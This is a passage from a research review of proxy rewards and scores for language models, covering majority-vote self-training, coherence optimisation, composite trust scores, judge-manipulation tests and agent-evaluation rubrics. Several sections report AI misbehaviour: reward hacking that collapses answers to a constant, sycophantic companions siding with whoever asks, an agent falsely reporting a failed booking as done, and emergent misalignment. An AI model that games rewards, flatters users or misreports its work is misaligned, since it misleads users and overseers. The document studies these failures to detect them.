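|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5 | 22.1 | 62.7 |
| AMC | 33.1 | 52.3 | 82.6 |
| MATH-500 | 59.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |

The model trained on the problems it was tested on, so some of the accuracy in the last column is probably memorisation. Majority votes still helped a good deal, and there was no collapse like the one on DAPO. But they fell furthest behind on the AIME, where the model was wrong more than nine times in ten at the start, so its most common answer must often have been wrong too. After training, it still got these problems wrong 78 per cent of the time, which could not be seen from how often its answers agreed.

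To reduce the problem, Yang and colleagues shrink the training updates for questions on which the model gives very few different answers. Together with a better way of counting votes, this raised average accuracy by about two percentage points. The adjustment slows the drift towards a single answer, but it does not reward the model for changing its answer. It also depends only on the number of different answers, so with 32 samples it would not apply to a question with 29 zeros and three stray answers, despite a majority ratio of 0.91.

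### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Given all this, majority votes work surprisingly often. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. A training step combines the votes on many questions into one update, and a question's own votes account for less than 1 per cent of the resulting change in the model's answer to it. A wrong vote therefore does little damage unless wrong votes on other questions push the model the same way. If the model drops a minus sign in one problem and misreads a diagram in another, the two errors push it in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. The effects of correct votes add up because those votes have more in common.

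The paper puts this into a formula. Let R be the size of the push in wrong directions, relative to the update that true answers would have produced. Then

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

B is the number of questions in the update, and ε is the share of them whose majority answer is wrong. The errors have typical size s_e and the correct updates have typical size s_g, while ρ_e and ρ_g measure how much each kind points in the same direction across questions.

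Suppose 30 per cent of the majorities are wrong, the sizes are equal, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to a value the researchers measured. If the errors have nothing in common (ρ_e = 0), more data reduces their effect, and R falls from 0.22 with 256 questions to 0.08 with 2,560. If the errors have as much in common as the correct updates do (ρ_e = 0.02), the same increase in data does little to remove them, and R falls only from 0.35 to 0.31.

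Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true rewards in different ways and comparing each resulting update with the correct one. In the table, 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and a negative number means the corrupted update points away from the correct one. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Agreement with the correct direction |
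|---|---|---|
| True rewards, some flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| True rewards, some flipped at random | 31% | 1.04 |
| True rewards, some flipped according to length | 20% | 0.29 |
| True rewards, some flipped according to length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

The length-based rule flipped the rewards of the longest correct replies and the shortest incorrect ones. It did far more damage than random flips at the same error rate, because it pushed the model towards short replies on every question. Majority votes behaved like random errors in all five models tested before training.

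Training on votes can even correct a model's mistakes on new problems. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps and tested it on 134 difficult problems that it had not trained on. Before training, its most common answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66.

Training on true answers still gave better results than training on votes. On the full test of 500 problems, the share of problems where the majority answer was correct rose from 74.7 per cent to 77.2 per cent after training on votes and to 84.5 per cent after training on true answers. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the direction of each update cannot explain this gap. They also found that errors at different steps had a little in common and built up slightly faster than expected by chance.

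This is compatible with the collapse on DAPO, which came hundreds of steps later. A model that has begun to answer "1" to every question makes the same mistake each time, and more data cannot remove a shared mistake. The experiment with Qwen3-4B was too short to show such a change. The model's replies did become much more random after step 15, but the researchers did not analyse that phase.

The two studies disagree about the remedy of keeping the original model's majority answers as fixed labels. Shafayat and colleagues got good results with it, but Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels lose much of the useful update, and they recommend taking votes from the current model instead. Fixed labels may be safer for long training runs and fresh votes better for short ones, but neither study compares them by length of run.

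### Coherence across different questions

A majority vote compares answers to the same question. A model can be unanimous that Anna is older than Ben, that Ben is older than Carl, and that Carl is older than Anna, and it will get the full reward on all three questions. A coherence score for contradiction among the model's own answers should catch this. (Scores for contradiction with the user's words or with a source are a separate matter.)

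Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define coherence as the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a whole set of answers:

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

To raise it, a program starts with one answer to each question, picks a question, and has the model answer it again given all its other current answers. The program repeats this many times. Given the first two answers about Anna, Ben and Carl, a competent model should assign the third a low probability.

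The paper argues that several methods by which models improve without feedback, including debates between copies of a model, raise coherence in this sense or something close to it. The information that makes this improvement possible comes from pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text. The main theorem concerns learning from a few labelled answers and many unlabelled questions, using methods that penalise a set of answers for being improbable under a prior, an initial estimate of which answers go together. The prior closest to the process that generates the correct answers gives the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy, and in practice the best available candidate is a pretrained model.

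In preliminary experiments, Qiu and colleagues also found that coherence measures tracked truthfulness better than an LLM judge did. This is encouraging for questions without an answer key, where direct grading by a judge is often the only alternative.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the prior, and a language model can be a poor prior because its predictions adapt to patterns in the preceding text. In an example with invented probabilities, a model gives each correct answer to 100 unrelated questions a probability of 0.6, so the whole set has a coherence of about −74. If every answer is "0" instead, the model gives each of the first five zeros a probability of 0.01, but once the pattern is established it gives each later zero a probability of 0.99. This set has a coherence of about −35, which is higher than the score for the correct answers.

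A good prior would prevent this mistake, because a hundred zeros in a row would be extremely unlikely under it. Known answers to some of the questions would also count against the zeros. It is therefore reasonable to optimise for coherence when the model has already learned the subject well and there are some labelled examples to constrain its answers.

### The same quarrel from both sides

None of these experiments dealt with relationships, but the same reasoning applies to a companion chatbot. In a hypothetical example, Ruth promised to look after her sister Nora's dog for a weekend, then cancelled on Friday evening to take an extra shift, so Nora missed a friend's wedding. Each sister separately asks the same chatbot whether Ruth was wrong to cancel.

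Suppose the companion tells every user "you were right". If Ruth repeats or rewords her question ten times, she will get the same verdict each time, for a majority ratio of 1.0. Nora will also get a ratio of 1.0 if she does the same. The companion has told Ruth that she was right to cancel and Nora that Ruth was wrong to cancel, but this contradiction appears only when someone compares the two conversations.

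A program that compares only the wording would miss this, because both sisters read "you were right". The test has to convert each reply into a verdict on Ruth's decision. It also has to give the companion the same facts in both versions, because a good adviser might reach a different verdict if Ruth left out the wedding. The advice can differ, since a sound companion might encourage Ruth to apologise and Nora to hear her out.

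The table shows how four imaginary companions would do. In the last test, Ruth cancels because she is in hospital, which ought to change the verdict.

| Companion | One sister rewords her question | Each sister asks | The facts change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells every user "you were right" | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Tells every user "you were wrong" | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Tells every user "you are both to blame" | Passes | Passes | Fails |
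| Weighs the facts | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Training on majority votes could make flattery worse. Suppose the companion sides with whichever sister is asking in 7 replies out of 10. Training then rewards those 7 replies in both conversations, which pushes the companion towards siding with the user every time. Wrong votes would not cancel out as they often do in mathematics, because siding with the user is the same mistake in every quarrel.

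A developer could instead reward the companion for giving both sisters the same verdict. This would penalise flattery but favour a companion that gives the same answer to every quarrel. A companion that independently reaches the correct verdict 80 per cent of the time in each conversation gives matching verdicts in 68 per cent of quarrels (0.8² + 0.2²). One that always blames both sisters gives matching verdicts in all of them.

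Coherence optimisation has the same weakness, and for quarrels the prior is also less trustworthy, because a pretrained model approximates what people write, and people often side with the friend telling the story. If the program processes both sisters' conversations together, it may detect that the verdicts conflict, but it could resolve the conflict by blaming both sisters.

The hospital version exposes the fixed answer because the verdict should change in that version. But someone first has to decide that a hospital stay excuses Ruth and an extra shift does not, and they can't determine that from a score based only on the companion's own answers.

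## Composite trust and coherence scores: does combining proxies help?

A model rewarded for consistency can learn to give every question the same answer, and one rewarded for hearts can learn to say goodbye too early. An obvious remedy is to combine several proxies into a composite score, so that a trick that raises only one of them is not enough. Researchers and companies have proposed several composite scores for trust and coherence, but most have had very little testing.

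### Estimating trust from the conversation

*A Quantum-Inspired Framework for Real-Time Trust Estimation in Human-AI Interaction* describes a pilot study that estimated users' trust in a chatbot after each turn of a conversation. Users first rated their initial trust, the risk they perceived and their prior knowledge. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini then scored the sentiment of each user message from −1 to 1. The other inputs were a readability score, a count of follow-up questions and an "accuracy" number from the same model. The framework combines the inputs by using each one to rotate the state of a simulated quantum bit, then converts a probability read from the final state into a trust estimate between 0 and 100.

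Fifteen participants gave 349 ratings of their own trust, and the estimates differed from these by −0.78 points on average. This average can hide large errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If half the estimates were 30 points too high and half were 30 points too low, it would be zero. The pilot also reports a strong correspondence between estimates and ratings, which is better evidence. But the calculation starts from the user's own statement of trust, and people who begin with high trust probably give higher ratings later too. It would be useful to know how much better the estimate is than simply repeating the initial rating.

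*A Quantum-Inspired Framework for Real-Time Trust Estimation in Human-AI Interaction* uses gpt-4o-mini to score a text's accuracy. The model's instructions, included in the supplement, are to fact-check the text, but they provide no source to check against. The resulting score is described in the supplement as a proxy for perceived confidence. The instructions also mistakenly set a score of about 0.5 for a text with one true and one false sentence. The middle of the scale is 0, so a half-false text counts as fairly accurate.

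If a chatbot flatters a user, the user's next message will probably be more cheerful, and the trust estimate should rise. That rise would be correct, since Cheng and colleagues found that people trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them. But a developer would be wrong to read the estimate as a measure of the chatbot's trustworthiness.

Some researchers display the proxies separately instead of adding them up. Communications of the ACM's *AIs Capture Trust Cues* describes VizTrust, a dashboard by Xin Wang of Binghamton University and colleagues. After each turn, several copies of the language model Mixtral rate the chatbot's competence, benevolence, integrity and predictability. The dashboard also shows the user's emotion, politeness and engagement, and it measures engagement by the length and informativeness of the user's messages. Showing the ratings separately avoids arbitrary weights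 and lets a designer see which one changed. But all four ratings of the chatbot come from the same model and the same conversation, so a charming reply may raise them all. A long message also counts as engagement, even if the user is repeating a correction the chatbot missed.

### Trust scores that change the system's behaviour

In Sedoshkin (2025), in *Relationship Management System*, the trust score helps to decide how a companion chatbot treats its user. After each session, the system estimates trust on a scale from 0 to 10 from features such as sentiment, politeness, turn-taking, response time and frequency of contact. It smooths the result by adding 30 per cent of the new estimate to 70 per cent of the old score. It then calculates the risk that the relationship is deteriorating:

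risk = 3.0 × fall in trust + 2.5 × fall in engagement + 2.0 × fall in frequency of contact + 1.5 × avoidance of topics + 1.0 × conflict

Each term runs from 0 to 1, so the maximum risk is 10. At a risk of 6 or more, the system starts a "recovery arc", a plan for the next few days that may include apologies, a softer tone and questions about what would help. The arc succeeds if the trust score rises by at least 0.5 or engagement by 2 points within three to seven days.

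The formula has no term for the quality of the chatbot's advice. Suppose a user discovers that the advice was bad and sensibly relies on it less. If trust, engagement and contact all fall as far as the formula can register, the risk is 7.5 and the system tries to win the user back. A user who has made new friends and chats less could reach 4.5, at which point the system prepares a recovery arc. An apology may then improve the user's mood and count as a successful repair, even if the advice stays the same. Sedoshkin includes safeguards, such as letting users opt out of recovery messages and trying only once to win back a user who has left. He also lists "over-apology loops" as an error, but does not trace them to the score.

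His evidence is too inconsistent to show whether the system works. The average error for trust is 0.46 points in the text but 0.80 in the table. For engagement, the correlation with human ratings is 0.78 in the text but 0.34 in the table. The table also reports perfect prediction of deteriorating relationships, and the numbers of users are left as placeholders.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, used a trust score to detect over-reliance in a preliminary study. Children aged 8 to 10 played a biology game in which an AI agent made partly wrong suggestions. They could accept a suggestion, question it or look for evidence. One version of the agent switched between a friendly, partner-like manner and a factual, tool-like one according to this score:

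S_t = a × text + b × choice + c × behaviour + d × response time

T_t = λ × T_(t−1) + (1 − λ) × S_t

S_t is the score for the current round and T_t is the smoothed score. The weights a to d add up to 1, and λ determines how much of the previous score carries over, which keeps the agent from switching too often. Liu and colleagues give no values for the weights or λ. The agent becomes more tool-like, with more evidence and explanation, when the score indicates over-reliance, and friendlier when the score is low.

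An advantage of this design is that it doesn't treat more trust as automatically better. But it works as intended only if the score can distinguish misplaced trust from justified trust. In this game, accepting a suggestion was always a mistake, but in ordinary use a child who accepts good advice would look just as reliant. Liu and colleagues also describe the switching inconsistently. They write that the agent became more tool-like when children expressed doubt, but doubt should lower the trust score, and a low score is supposed to make the agent friendlier. Under that rule, a child with good reason to doubt the agent could get a friendlier agent when evidence would be more useful.

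The study had 12 children and 11 valid sessions, only two of which used the switching agent. In both, the agent moved from a friendly manner to a tool-like one. One child looked for evidence, and the other was the only child in the study who accepted the faulty suggestion. Liu and colleagues treat this as a sign that the mechanism can run, but do not claim to measure what children really feel.

### How reliably language models infer users' states

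A composite score also inherits the random errors of its inputs. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) tested whether language models give the same answer when they assess the same conversation again. The researchers divided 15 call-centre calls into 552 segments and had three models assess each segment four times on 213 measures, ranging from word counts to emotion, empathy and engagement.

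They calculated the reliability of a single assessment as

reliability = (B − W) / (B + 3W)

B measures how much the scores vary between segments, and W measures how much they vary when the same model repeats the same segment. The 3 is the number of repetitions minus one. A reliability of 1 means every repetition gives the same score, while a value near 0 means the scores are almost entirely noise. Krzemińska and colleagues call a reliability of at least 0.9 excellent.

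| Measure | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words in the current turn | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Empathy of the call-centre worker | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Change in how positive the emotion was | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.25 |

Only 31 of the 213 measures had excellent reliability in all three models, and most of these were counts or lengths. Only 9 of the 31 had nearly identical values across the models. A company that replaces the model behind its trust score may therefore see the score change even if its users feel the same.

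Averaging four assessments raised the number of measures with excellent reliability in all three models from 31 to 89, but only 19 of those 89 had nearly identical values across models. Averaging is also of limited use for a chatbot that has to respond immediately. Repeatability is necessary but not sufficient, since a model that always mistakes politeness for trust would give perfectly repeatable scores. Krzemińska and colleagues did not test whether the assessments were correct.

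The poor results for changes in emotion matter most for systems that react to a change in the user's state. Subtracting an earlier score from a later one cancels most of what they have in common, but not their errors. Suppose a trust score has a reliability of 0.8 and users' true trust correlates at 0.8 between successive sessions. The difference between two scores then has a reliability of 0.44, so more than half of its variation is noise. Smoothing helps, but it delays the response to a real loss of trust.

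Newer models may do better. Gemini 2.5 Flash had excellent reliability on 126 measures, compared with 46 for its predecessor, although it did worse on measures of users' lasting preferences and style. But the measures that did well in all three models were mostly things like word counts, which are among the easiest to raise without improving anything.

### Director-AI: when a true reply fails

Director-AI, a program from the Swiss institute ANULUM, scores a chatbot's replies and can block them before the user sees them. It is meant to catch invented facts, and ANULUM's *Scoring* gives its formula:

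coherence = 1 − (0.6 × H_logical + 0.4 × H_factual)

H_logical is a small language model's estimate of the probability that the reply contradicts the user's prompt. H_factual measures how far the reply deviates from a knowledge base of documents that the operator trusts. A reply with a coherence score below 0.5 fails. The front page of ANULUM's *Director-AI* documentation gives the same weights for version 3.14.0. The package had reached version 3.15.3 by June 2026, and its description in ANULUM's *Director-AI* still lists the same two signals.

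Suppose a customer writes, "My warranty lasts three years, so I can still send this back", while the knowledge base states that it lasts two. One reply correctly tells the customer that the warranty has expired. It contradicts the prompt but hardly deviates from the facts, so give it 0.9 for H_logical and 0.05 for H_factual. Its coherence is

1 − (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.44

and it fails. Another reply agrees that the customer has three years. With 0.05 for H_logical and 0.6 for H_factual, its coherence is

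1 − (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.73

and it passes.

Changing the pass mark cannot solve this, because the false reply scores higher, so any mark that passes the true reply also passes the false one. ANULUM's own examples often use 0.3, which both replies pass. *Director-AI* (Sotek, 2026) lists defaults of 0.3 and 0.6 for different parts of an earlier version, and at 0.6 only the false reply passes.

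A reply that agrees completely with the user cannot fail on factual errors alone, because even the largest possible deviation from the knowledge base leaves its coherence at 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. But a completely accurate reply fails if its probability of contradicting the prompt exceeds 0.83.

This happens because the formula treats the user's prompt as a standard of correctness. If a user says she cannot travel before noon and the chatbot recommends a 9:15 train, contradicting the prompt is a fault. But if the user is mistaken about a fact, a good reply has to contradict the prompt. H_logical treats both cases the same, and it has the larger weight.

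ANULUM lets operators choose other weights and suggests several combinations for different uses. The table shows what happens to the two replies.

| Weight on the prompt | Weight on the facts | True correction | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 (default) | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

The true reply scores higher once the weight on the prompt falls below about 0.39. At 0.3 both replies still pass the default mark, and at 0 only the true one does. But a weight of 0 also removes the check on whether the chatbot followed the user's request. A better design would separate the user's requests and constraints from her factual claims, then compare the reply with the requests and constraints and check the claims against the knowledge base.

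That works only if the knowledge base covers the subject. ANULUM warns that, without a knowledge base, its standard settings for regulated fields rejected every acceptable answer in a medical test and a financial test. The problem would be worse for a companion chatbot, because no document settles who was at fault in most quarrels.

The inputs in this example are invented, and the real model might score a polite correction below 0.9 for contradiction. Many questions to a customer service chatbot also contain no claim to contradict. But people who ask for personal advice usually describe what happened and who was to blame, so this kind of coherence score would often reward a chatbot for accepting their account.

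ANULUM's main accuracy figure is also no evidence that 0.6 and 0.4 are good weights, because it describes only one component, the contradiction model. That model achieved a balanced accuracy of 75.6 per cent on 29,320 examples from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that tests whether a text supports a claim. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing would get 50 per cent. ANULUM also has a computer-checked proof that text scoring below the threshold cannot reach the user. The program is therefore guaranteed to block a true correction if its score is wrongly below the threshold.

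### Are several proxies harder to game than one?

The main argument for composite scores is that their components have different weaknesses. A chatbot can raise its tone score with exclamation marks, but these do nothing for its accuracy. Random errors also tend to cancel out. If k proxies have errors of the same variance and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their average is

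variance of one proxy × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Averaging four proxies with unrelated errors reduces the error variance to a quarter of that of a single proxy. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 85 per cent, and adding more proxies cannot bring it below 80 per cent. Averaging four proxies that are all influenced by charm is therefore not much better than using one.

How the proxies are combined matters too. In the invented example below, all three have equal weight, and the minimum for each is 0.5.

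| | User's sentiment | Reported trust | Accuracy | Weighted sum | Geometric mean | Meets every minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound chatbot | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Charming chatbot | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.65 | No |

A weighted sum lets charm make up for errors, so the charming chatbot wins. This is also how Director-AI's false reply passed, and how Meta's heart reward could outweigh a loss in helpfulness. The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, which penalizes a very low score more heavily. But doubling one score still makes up for halving another. If the charming chatbot's accuracy rose from 0.3 to 0.4, its geometric mean would be 0.71 and it would win again.

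Separate minimums rule out such trade-offs, because charm can't make up for an accuracy below 0.5. Han and colleagues' idea of giving credit for hearts only when helpfulness is already high works the same way. But somebody has to choose the minimums, and a developer gains nothing by raising accuracy above 0.5.

Suppose frequency of contact, one of the inputs to Sedoshkin's trust score, replaces accuracy, and the sound chatbot gets 0.7 for it while the charming one gets 0.9, because people like to return to a chatbot that agrees with them. The charming chatbot's weighted sum and geometric mean are now both 0.93, and it meets every minimum. The sound chatbot still has 0.70 on both averages.

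None of the three rules helps here, because raising a component never lowers the result in any of them. Under any such rule, a behaviour that raises every component cannot lower the composite score. Agreeing with the user can plausibly improve the user's mood, reported trust and willingness to return, while avoiding any contradiction with the prompt. Adding another proxy that rewards agreement makes the composite look better supported without correcting this problem.

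Changing the combining rule does not fix Director-AI either. With the default weights, a geometric mean gives the true correction 0.25 and the false agreement 0.67, so the true reply scores even lower than before. Separate minimums of 0.5 for agreement with the prompt and with the facts would reject both replies, which blocks the false one but leaves the customer without an answer.

A composite needs a component that gets worse when the chatbot agrees wrongly. Niels Bellens, an independent researcher, proposes something similar for companion chatbots in *The Mathematics of Honesty*. The Relational Alignment score combines attachment risk with real-world usefulness to detect when a helpful tool is turning into an "emotional crutch". Bellens's *Reality-Aligned Intelligence Explained* describes attachment risk as a particular concern for minors and vulnerable users.

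The idea is promising because a behaviour that makes people dependent should count against the chatbot even if they enjoy it. But Bellens gives no formula or data for the score. If it were a weighted sum, high usefulness could offset a dangerous level of attachment. If usefulness came from users' own ratings, people attached to the chatbot might also rate it more useful, in which case the two components would no longer balance each other.

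### A minimum for coherence

Combining scores can help when one prevents a misreading of the other. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) examines why a language model trained on bad advice in one field starts giving harmful replies on unrelated subjects. An LLM judge rated each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, which here means roughly that the text is intelligible, whether or not it contradicts the user. A reply counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

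The minimum matters because training can damage a model so badly that it writes garbled text. A judge may give such text a low alignment score, even though it expresses no harmful intention. Averaging the alignment and coherence scores could then rank garbled text below a harmful reply. A fluent reply that recommends a crime might get 10 for alignment and 95 for coherence, for an average of 52.5, while a harmless jumble of words with scores of 50 and 5 would average 27.5.

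However, the coherence minimum creates its own loophole. A model that wrote only garbled text would have a misalignment rate of zero, so a treatment that broke the model could appear to have repaired it. To rule this out, evaluators also have to check coherence separately.

Nadaf reported both misalignment and coherence when testing a way to prevent misalignment by removing a particular pattern from the model's internal activity throughout training. The share of misaligned replies fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, and average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3. At that average, no more than about 7 per cent of the replies can have scored below 50, even if all the others scored 100, so garbled text cannot explain the fall in misalignment.

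The cut-offs still depend on the judge. Nadaf found that the judge gave only about ten different alignment scores, so the rate of replies scoring below 30 mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score. His main measure was therefore the probability the model assigned to misaligned replies relative to aligned ones. The treatment also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, a drawback that neither alignment nor coherence scores would reveal.

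## How tests are designed to catch gaming

Reading Director-AI's formula is enough to see that a false reply may outscore a true one. Most relational scores have no formula, because a language model produces them as a judge or a simulated user. Testers can still change a reply in a known way and check whether the score changes as it should. An adversarial test of this kind tries to raise the score without improving the target, or to worsen the target without lowering the score.

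### Three requirements for a score

Researchers usually validate an automatic score by checking that it agrees with human ratings. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, argue that this is only one of three requirements. They studied scores that compare a text with a reference, such as a model answer or another person's review of the same paper. A good score should

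- agree with human ratings of ordinary texts,
- fall when somebody removes or corrupts information (sensitivity to degradation), and
- not rise when somebody rewrites the text without adding information (robustness to manipulation).

A useless score can meet one of these requirements. If it gives every text 5 out of 10, manipulation won't raise it, but it also won't fall when a text is made worse.

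The researchers used seven collections of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They degraded the texts in six ways:

- swapping in a text about something else
- deleting every other sentence
- deleting every other sentence and having a language model fill the gaps
- cutting the text to about a tenth of its length
- reversing its verdict
- writing a new text from superficial information, such as a paper's abstract

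The six manipulations were rephrasing the text, adding empty filler sentences, making its opinions more positive, making them more negative, hedging every claim, and exaggerating every claim. A score failed a degradation test if its average did not fall significantly, and failed a manipulation test if its average rose significantly.

| Score | Correlation with human ratings, lowest to highest of four collections | Degradation tests failed, of 37 | Manipulation tests failed, of 30 |
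|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| Comparison of whole texts (TVD-MI) | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Comparison statement by statement | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

On every collection, an LLM judge produced the score that agreed best with people, but manipulation raised the LLM judges' scores in 60 to 87 per cent of the tests. A developer who checked only agreement with people would have chosen one of the easiest scores to inflate.

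### What raised the judges' scores

Some manipulations worked far better than others. The next table adds up the results for the four judges.

| Manipulation | Tests in which it raised the score |
|---|---|
| Hedge every claim | 20 of 20 |
| Exaggerate every claim | 19 of 20 |
| Rephrase | 22 of 28 |
| Make the opinions more positive | 8 of 12 |
| Make the opinions more negative | 7 of 12 |
| Add empty filler | 7 of 28 |

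Hedging and exaggerating both worked almost every time, even though they are opposites. In each case a language model had rewritten the text, and the judges were probably rewarding the polish of the rewrite more than any particular stance. That would also explain why filler, which leaves the original sentences unchanged, did so badly.

To test whether warmth raises a trust score, evaluators can have a language model rewrite the same reply twice, once in a warm tone and once in a flat one, and compare the scores. This minimal pair isolates warmth better than comparing a warm rewrite with the original reply, which tests warmth together with the polish that rewriting adds.

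On reviews of conference papers, rephrasing raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores by 0.25 standard deviations and GPT-5-mini's by 0.17. GPT-4o-mini raised its scores by 1.1 to 1.7 standard deviations when reviews became more favourable.

Some failures may not be the judge's fault. A rephrased text may be easier to follow, so a reader could reasonably give it a slightly higher mark. One of the degradations is also questionable. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote new answers to medical questions from the question alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals. Xu and colleagues count this as rewarding a superficial answer, but the originals also came from language models, and Haiku may have written better ones. A degradation test needs evidence that the altered text is worse, so it would help to have doctors compare the two sets.

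### Scoring shared information

No manipulation raised the statement-by-statement comparison, which Xu and colleagues designed themselves. A language model splits the reference into separate statements and checks which of them the text supports. It then does the same with references that belong to unrelated tasks:

score = share of its own reference's statements supported − share of unrelated references' statements supported

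Suppose a review supports 6 of the 8 statements in another review of the same paper, and 1 of the 8 in a review of a different paper. Its score is the difference, 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. A remark such as "this is an interesting contribution" fits both papers equally well, so it doesn't raise the score.

The design relies on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It implies that rewriting a text without seeing the reference cannot increase the information the two share. The score only estimates this shared information. If the average estimate is never off by more than ε, rewriting can raise the average score by at most 2ε. This error bound must also hold for the manipulated texts, and the estimate may be much less accurate for strange texts than for ordinary ones.

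In this method, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked whether a text supported a particular statement. When the same model judged texts directly, manipulation had raised its scores in 20 of 30 tests. The improvement must therefore come from the narrower question, which leaves less room for style to affect the answer than asking how good the text is.

However, the new score agreed less with human ratings than Haiku did as a direct judge. On the two peer-review collections with human ratings, the new score had correlations of 0.20 and 0.47, while Haiku had 0.46 and 0.57. The method also needs a reference, and there is no single correct reply to someone whose father has just died. Several counsellors could each write a reference, but if the references flatter the user, a flattering reply will score well.

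### When two wordings of the same thing score differently

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, prove a simple result about rewording. They imagine a regulator who audits how much harmful content a platform recommends to children. A program gives each item a harm score from 0 to 1, and the audit averages these scores over everything the platform recommends. The regulator also publishes groups of items with the same meaning. One group contains four sentences, which say that the writer hates, despises, detests or loathes women.

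The audit score is invariant if it depends only on how often the platform recommends items from each group, not on which wordings the platform picks. Burnat and Davidson prove that the score is not invariant if two items in the same group have different harm scores.

Suppose one platform recommends only the first item and another recommends only the second. Each platform's audit score is then the harm score of the item it recommends. Both take all their recommendations from the same group, so children see the same amount of harmful content, but the audit scores differ. A platform can therefore improve its score by switching from one wording to the other.

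The proof is useful to testers because they can reveal the weakness with a single pair of wordings, without knowing how the scoring program works.

### The repair and what it costs

The proposed repair, which Burnat and Davidson call the semantic envelope, gives every item the highest harm score in its group. Any repair that treats all wordings alike and never lowers a score must give every item at least that score, so the semantic envelope raises scores as little as possible.

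The paper illustrates this with an invented catalogue in which one harmful item scores 0.85 in its original wording and 0.10 in another. If the regulator allows an average score of up to 0.10, the platform can pass by recommending only the second wording, even though everything it shows is then harmful. With the repair, both wordings score 0.85, and the platform's most profitable way to pass is to show no harmful items.

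The next table gives the averages for 500 randomly generated catalogues with a limit of 0.20. The platform's benefit stands for something like engagement.

| How the audit scores an item | Share of recommendations that are harmful | Platform's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| By its own wording | 100% | 0.887 |
| By the average of its group | 26.6% | 0.712 |
| By the highest score in its group | 11.6% | 0.684 |

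The repair reduced the platform's benefit by 23 per cent. These catalogues were synthetic, and every harmful item had a low-scoring rewording that the platform slightly preferred, so the 100 per cent result is weak evidence about real platforms.

The repair also limits the harm that can hide behind a given score:

harmful share ≤ audit score / lowest group score among the harmful groups

If the audit score is 0.20 and the lowest group score is 0.85, at most 23.5 per cent of the recommendations are harmful. But if the program misses every wording in one harmful group and its highest score there is 0.05, the limit is 400 per cent, which rules nothing out.

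The regulator has to group items correctly. If it puts one harmful item in a harmless group, the platform can recommend that item freely, so a low average error rate in the grouping gives little protection. Burnat and Davidson do not consider platforms that invent new wordings or lobby the regulator over the groups.

For a trust score, where high is good, the equivalent repair would give every wording in a group the group's lowest score. This suits a score for accuracy or trustworthiness, but it would ruin a score for affective alignment, which should distinguish "Expired." from "I'm sorry, but your warranty has run out," a warmer statement of the same fact.

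### How often a judge passes failed work

An LLM judge that gives credit for failed work is over-crediting. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, measure this with the false-pass rate:

false-pass rate = failed attempts that the judge passes / all failed attempts

One test used simulated customer-service tasks in which software checks the database afterwards to establish the true outcome. In one failed attempt, the booking tool returned an error because the payment did not add up, but the AI agent told the customer it had made the booking. A judge with generic instructions passed this attempt. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to tell the same lie from the feedback of users who could not see the error.

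Quinn and colleagues' method, RubricForge, improves the judge's marking instructions. A language model is given the attempts the judge marked wrongly, along with their true outcomes, and rewrites the instructions. After many rounds, the method keeps the version whose marks agree best with known outcomes on a separate set of attempts. The judge then marks new attempts without access to the database.

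| Judge's instructions | Failed attempts passed, of 52 | Successful attempts passed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 9 | 2 |
| Generic, with four marked examples | 17 | 3 |
| RubricForge | 6 | 2 |

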